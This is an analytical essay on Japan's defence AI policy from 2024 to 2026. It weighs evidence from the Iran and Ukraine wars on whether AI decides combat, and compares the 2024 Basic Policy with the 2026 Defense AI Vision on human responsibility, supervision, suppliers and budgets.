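Haruka Tomida, the ministry official whose commentary RSIS published in February 2025, described the ministry's progress as "cautious but steady". She pointed out that work was already under way in all seven priority areas and expected the policy to speed it up. She also saw "severe shortages" of data and skilled people, and read the policy as a sign that the ministry was determined to become an "AI-ready" organisation. Her judgment is informed, but she wrote only seven months after the policy appeared and four months before the guidelines, and she gives no figures that would let readers check whether progress was steady.

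Much of the record fits her view that the policy built on existing work. The outside advisers, the data infrastructure, the inquiry about generative AI and the cabinet's plans for unmanned assets all came before it, and SHIELD would probably exist in some form without the Basic Policy.

The clearest exception is the Responsible AI Guidelines, which the ministry wrote because the policy had promised them. The policy has also changed how the ministry presents its plans. Its fiscal 2027 budget request sorts AI projects under the policy's seven areas. AI has also risen in rank, from a chapter among the "common foundations" in the fiscal 2026 request, along with defence production and climate change, to first among nine priorities in the fiscal 2027 request. The policy may have contributed to that rise, but so may the war in Ukraine, which the ministry cites at length to explain why it wants AI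 and drones. No public evidence separates the two influences, or shows that any particular system reached the SDF sooner because of the policy.

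## Has AI changed warfare as the policy expected, and why was the policy revised in 2026?

Part 2 of the Basic Policy opens with the forecast that "in the near future, the use of AI will decide the character of combat" (近い将来、ＡＩの活用が戦闘様相を決する). Japan's Ministry of Defense presents this as a possibility that unnamed others have pointed out. It gives no date, probability or way of telling whether the forecast has come true.

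The term 戦闘様相 refers to what fighting looks like, so the ministry is literally saying that it expects AI to decide how forces fight, and it makes no claim about which side wins. The next sentence supports this reading by mentioning faster, more precise and more efficient combat, fewer human errors and savings in staff. But "decide" is a strong verb for a gain in efficiency, and the ministry adds that people also call AI a potential "game-changer", so a reader could fairly conclude that the side with better AI will win.

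The weak reading is that AI speeds up targeting and decisions. Evidence for it would come from comparing how quickly a force hits a target after finding it with how quickly it did so before it had AI. The strong reading, that AI decides who wins, would need a war in which the side with better AI won without also having more aircraft, missiles and money. A superpower's victory over a much weaker country would prove little, since most people would have expected it anyway. Its failure to win would be more informative, because superior AI would have fallen short even with every other advantage.

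### Speed in the Iran war

The most direct evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The opening campaign lasted about 40 days before a ceasefire, according to Air SDF major Watanabe (2026) in *米軍によるイランへの攻撃に見る「アメリカ流の戦争方法」*. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir. With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is roughly 400 targets a day after the first day.

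The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a South Korean research body, considers the US-Iran war the first in which AI coordinated every step from finding a target to striking it, within minutes or seconds. Its *미국-이란 전쟁 분석* attributes the pace partly to large language models. In *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, the Japanese newspaper commentator Akita (2026) also says that AI greatly shortened decision cycles. Strike counts alone can't show how much of this speed was due to AI, because the number of targets a force hits in a day also depends on the aircraft and missiles within range and on how long its planners had to prepare.

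In its own analysis of the conflict, published on 4 September, the ministry concluded that a new way of fighting, which combines large numbers of drones with AI, had become established. The US military was using AI to choose targets and means of attack, which made its decisions faster and its operations far more efficient, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). In 2024 the ministry had cited American and Chinese programmes as reasons for urgency. By 2026 an official was also warning that the SDF would find it difficult to cooperate with US forces if it could not keep up with them.

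The ministry had an interest in this conclusion because it was judging its own expectation while asking for money to act on it. Its officials discussed the analysis on 31 August, the same day as its fiscal 2027 budget request, which ranked AI first among its priorities. However, outside assessments agree with the ministry about speed. The Washington Institute has no stake in Japan's budget, and its *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reaches the same conclusion about American targeting.

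### Speed without victory

The ministry also openly acknowledged US difficulties against Iran, which resisted with methods that do not require better AI. Lin's *警惕！日本防卫省公开首个美伊战事报告* (2026), published by a Chinese state-run outlet, relays the Mainichi newspaper's account of the ministry's analysis. The ministry wrote that Iran had kept resisting a far stronger opponent by using the depth of its territory and closing the Strait of Hormuz. US forces had reportedly used up so many missiles that their stocks would take years to recover. The ministry concluded that a country can use its geography to inflict unacceptable damage on a stronger attacker while losing relatively little, and that Japan, surrounded by sea, should look for similar methods.

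KIDA adds that Iran dispersed its command, so killing its leaders did not end the war. It also says Iran wore down its enemies with swarms of cheap drones, at a cost ratio of 600 to 1. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* reports that AI made Iranian operations faster and larger. But the company attributes Iran's resilience to older methods such as proxy attacks, information warfare and state control, and does not think Iran needed the most advanced AI. Recorded Future sells intelligence on digital threats, so it has little reason to play down AI.

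Early judgments of the Iran war have not held up. In May, Yang (2026) wrote in *이란 전쟁이 韓 국방에 던진 질문은*, for a South Korean think tank, that the United States had neutralised Iran's forces in a short time and that the centre of war was shifting from weapons platforms to the speed of decisions. Six months later, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems were built to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

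Air power has a similar history. Watanabe recalls that some theorists claimed it could decide wars by itself. That view gained support after the 1991 Gulf War but has been questioned more recently. The Iran war supports the weak reading of the ministry's forecast and is strong evidence against the idea that better AI is enough to win. It does not rule out that AI could decide a war between forces of similar strength, where a small lead in speed might matter more.

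Speed also contributed to civilian deaths. On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 123 children, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Japanese security site セキュリティ対策Lab in *米軍、AIの標的選定ミスでイランの小学校を攻撃* (2026). An internal Pentagon inquiry blamed a combination of out-of-date target information, excessive reliance on Maven, less time for review, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The Basic Policy's general call for human involvement would not have prevented this situation, because people still had a review to carry out, but with less time and fewer colleagues to help them.

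### Ukraine

The ministry's other main case is Ukraine. Its annual white paper, which the cabinet approved on 4 August 2026, described a new era of warfare driven by AI, drones and other emerging technologies, and argued for closer ties with technology companies and start-ups, as Robson and Kusumoto (2026) reported for Stars and Stripes. The illustrated edition of the ministry's *令和8年版 防衛白書* (2026) discusses the invasion of Ukraine in a passage on the new ways of fighting that keep emerging as technology advances. An earlier ministry briefing, *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), grouped these changes under three headings: awareness, decision-making and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape what people believe); large numbers of drones and the means to counter them; and long wars. AI can help with all three, but sustaining a long war depends largely on stockpiles, factories and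 people.

Before the invasion, Russia had 2,900 tanks to Ukraine's 900, and its air force had 1,200 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 120, according to *戦争と技術進歩* (2026) by Keiji Ono of the ministry's research institute. Many people expected a short war. Ukraine held out, which is better evidence for the importance of new methods than anything in Iran, because in Ukraine the weaker side used them. Still, it is hard to credit AI in particular. Ono puts Russian drone production in 2025 at three to four million, and that quantity matters whether or not the drones use AI. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that AI-powered attack drones and targeting systems are in use in Ukraine, which shows that AI plays a part but not how large a part.

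In an April 2026 report on AI, the ministry's Defense Science and Technology Board went further than the ministry, writing that fast decisions based on combined information determine whether an operation succeeds. The board's reports do not represent official policy. Its claim comes close to the strong reading, though a successful operation does not always win the war, as the United States found in Iran. A second board report, *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（情報/通信）* (2026), describes how false news spread through the accounts of military personnel and officials before the invasion of Ukraine, and how phishing attacks on the government and armed forces continued throughout the fighting. The board argues that public opinion has become a main battleground that can influence a conflict's outcome even in peacetime. The Basic Policy mentioned this only briefly, under intelligence collection.

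### The Defense AI Vision

Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi told parliament in October 2026 that he would revise the Basic Policy to match the upcoming security documents, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (Lavrentieva, *Япония представит новую концепцию применения ИИ в сфере обороны*, 2026). The result was the Defense AI Vision of 27 November, subtitled "Changing warfare, unchanging mission".

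The ministry also had reasons besides the recent wars. In 2024 it described AI as a tool that answers problems people give it. The Vision also covers "AI agents", which connect to several systems and carry out a series of tasks within the authority people give them, and "physical AI", which helps robots perceive and act. It also mentions "data-centric warfare", an approach the US military is pursuing, and Japan's limited staff, time and money. 日本時事新聞, which gives the fullest account of the text, reports that the ministry wants to move from separate uses of AI to changing how it exercises defence power as a whole.

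It sums up that aim in three "shifts". The SDF should turn information into decisions and action quickly, humans should command and bear responsibility, and the ministry should choose its AI for itself and keep improving it. Five principles follow:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and follows laws and rules.
3. AI is safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry can keep using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
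5. Projects start from the mission, with fast introduction and improvement.

The table compares the two texts on the points where they differ most.

| Subject | Basic Policy (2024) | Defense AI Vision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | AI supports human judgment; users must ensure human involvement | Humans also set AI's purpose and authority, supervise it, can intervene, and bear final responsibility |
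| Type of AI | Machine learning, including generative AI | Agents and physical AI as well |
| Suppliers | Smooth cooperation with companies | Cooperation, but with the ability to modify, stop or replace their products |
| Official in charge | A bureau head acts in effect as chief data officer | The chief digital officer also holds the AI and data posts |
| Measure of success | None | Change in missions and daily work |
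| Budgets and dates | No budgets, almost no dates | Left to a later implementation plan |

The policy still lists seven fields, but they have changed. Target detection is no longer a separate field, and analysing radar tracks and satellite images now falls under intelligence analysis. Command and control, unmanned assets, cybersecurity, logistics and office work remain. The new field covers education and training, along with language support for work abroad such as UN peace operations. The ministry says it wants to connect the fields, rather than multiply uses of AI, so that information flows without a break from collection to the commander's decision and to the movement and supply of units.

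Having a single official may be less of a change than it seems. If the same bureau head still serves as chief digital officer, the Vision mainly adds responsibility for AI and makes the titles official. The ministry has left the powers of this official's planned data management office to a separate decision.

The ministry does not appear to have formally withdrawn the Basic Policy. Kyodo News, in a report carried by The Straits Times, calls the Vision a revision, while the ministry says it is keeping and developing the earlier ideas on human involvement, data, staff and responsible use. The four tests for suitable work may therefore still apply. Where the texts conflict, officials will presumably follow the newer one.

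### Firmer words on responsibility, looser supervision

The new wording strengthens human responsibility, as Kyodo reports, but supervision may become lighter. The ministry wants people to define what a system is for and what it may do, watch it as closely as the risk requires, and step in when necessary, rather than merely check what it produces. For example, if an AI agent orders spare parts for a base, a supply officer might set a spending limit and review only the orders that exceed it, instead of approving each of 200 orders a day.

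This makes sense for spare parts, and probably for much cyber defence. It is also the only practical way to use agents that take many steps in quick succession. For weapons, it would weaken human control unless the ministry still required human approval of each attack, a question it has postponed to the implementation plan. The ministry is stricter about command and control, where it says it does not want AI to make the decisions. As in 2024, AI would only prepare options for the commander.

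The principle on safety partly addresses domain shift. The ministry now calls for monitoring in use, regular reassessment, checks after each update and, if necessary, a return to the earlier version. It also plans to look for substitutes so that drones and supply units can keep operating when communications fail or AI is unavailable. Without substitutes, a force that relied on AI for its speed would struggle as soon as an enemy jammed its communications.

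The ministry promises to judge the programme by what changes in missions, "not by how many AI systems were introduced". Its measures include the quality and speed of decisions, the safety and workload of personnel, total cost, and whether units really use a system. It would compare results before and after, then continue, expand, alter or end each priority project. This is clearly better than counting projects, but some of the measures are harder to apply than others. A headquarters can easily show that it decides in ten minutes instead of an hour. Showing that it decides better is much harder, because nobody tests the rejected plans. If the ministry reports mostly what it can measure, it could repeat the mistake that Feldstein attributes to leaders in the Iran war.

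### Suppliers, targets and a defensive posture

The ministry wants to avoid depending on particular suppliers and also to keep pace with the United States, but these aims conflict. In August 2026, Kyodo reported that the ministry was studying American AI for the SDF's command system, including help with issuing orders, and raised the problem of depending too heavily on particular suppliers. Two Chinese reports relayed the story, Beijing Daily's *日本自卫队指挥体系或引入美国AI* (2026) and a Sina report that names Palantir as one candidate. Buying the system that US forces already use would probably be the quickest way to work at their speed, but it would make Japan dependent on a foreign company for one of its most sensitive functions. KIDA points to a further risk from the Iran war, in which a private AI company refused certain uses on ethical grounds and left a gap in governance.

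The ministry says Japan can be independent without making everything domestically. It would compare foreign and domestic products on performance, safety and reliable supply, and check before buying whether it could take its data and specifications elsewhere when a contract ends. It would also keep enough expertise to evaluate and improve the systems itself. The journalist Hiroaki Kojima, in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (2026), thinks this is hard to achieve when a few American companies dominate the market. He suspects that the ministry assumes it will use American models and mainly wants to be free to switch or stop using them. This aim is more modest but realistic, provided that the ministry pays to maintain an alternative.

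To avoid misidentifying targets, the ministry tells users to check AI's proposals against other sources and their own expertise. It says systems should show, as far as possible, the information behind a proposal, how certain it is and its limits. In Minab, a visible date on the target data might have helped. But the Pentagon inquiry also blamed shortened reviews and missing staff, and training cannot make up for either. The ministry would have to guarantee reviewers enough time, which may mean giving up some of the speed it wants.

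It would be harder to settle who was responsible if an SDF strike went wrong in the same way. The fault might lie with the engineers, the reviewer, the commander, whoever failed to update the data, or the officials who cut the review staff. The ministry's principle that humans bear final responsibility rules out blaming the machine but leaves open which of these people would answer for the error. The ministry wants a record of the data and processing behind each decision, as far as is technically possible, and an investigator would need that record before assigning blame.

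A more political objection concerns Japan's exclusively defence-oriented policy, under which it uses force only after an attack and only as far as self-defence requires. Lin cites unnamed analysts who say that Japan is abandoning this posture in favour of active attack. The outlet belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own reasons to oppose Japanese rearmament. The concern still has substance, because software that finds targets faster works equally well for defending an island and for striking a base in another country. The ministry replies in its illustrated white paper that stronger defences should convince a would-be invader to give up. Its interest in how Iran held out also fits a defensive purpose. Whether Japan's posture remains defensive depends on the targets and weapons that the government connects to AI, not on AI alone.

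### The three security documents

The Vision came out before the larger decisions on strategy and spending. The government plans to revise the three security documents by the end of 2026. In its budget request, Japan's Ministry of Defense argues that conditions have changed faster than it assumed in 2022 and says it wants to transform the country's defences within five years. In September, Kyodo reported that the full use of AI would be at the core of the revision and that the draft buildup program included buying more than 50,000 unmanned assets, according to Sina's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of AI use because it does not distinguish between vehicles that act on their own and those that a person steers throughout.

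The ministry may get less money than it wants. In late November the government was considering a total of just under 60 trillion yen for the five years from fiscal 2027, according to a Kyodo report that Kojima cites. The ministry had estimated that it needed 70 to 80 trillion, so the shortfall would be at least 14 percent and perhaps more than 25 percent. A tighter budget strengthens the case for AI that saves staff time, but it also makes it harder to pay for the data work, reviewers and spare suppliers that the Vision's principles depend on.
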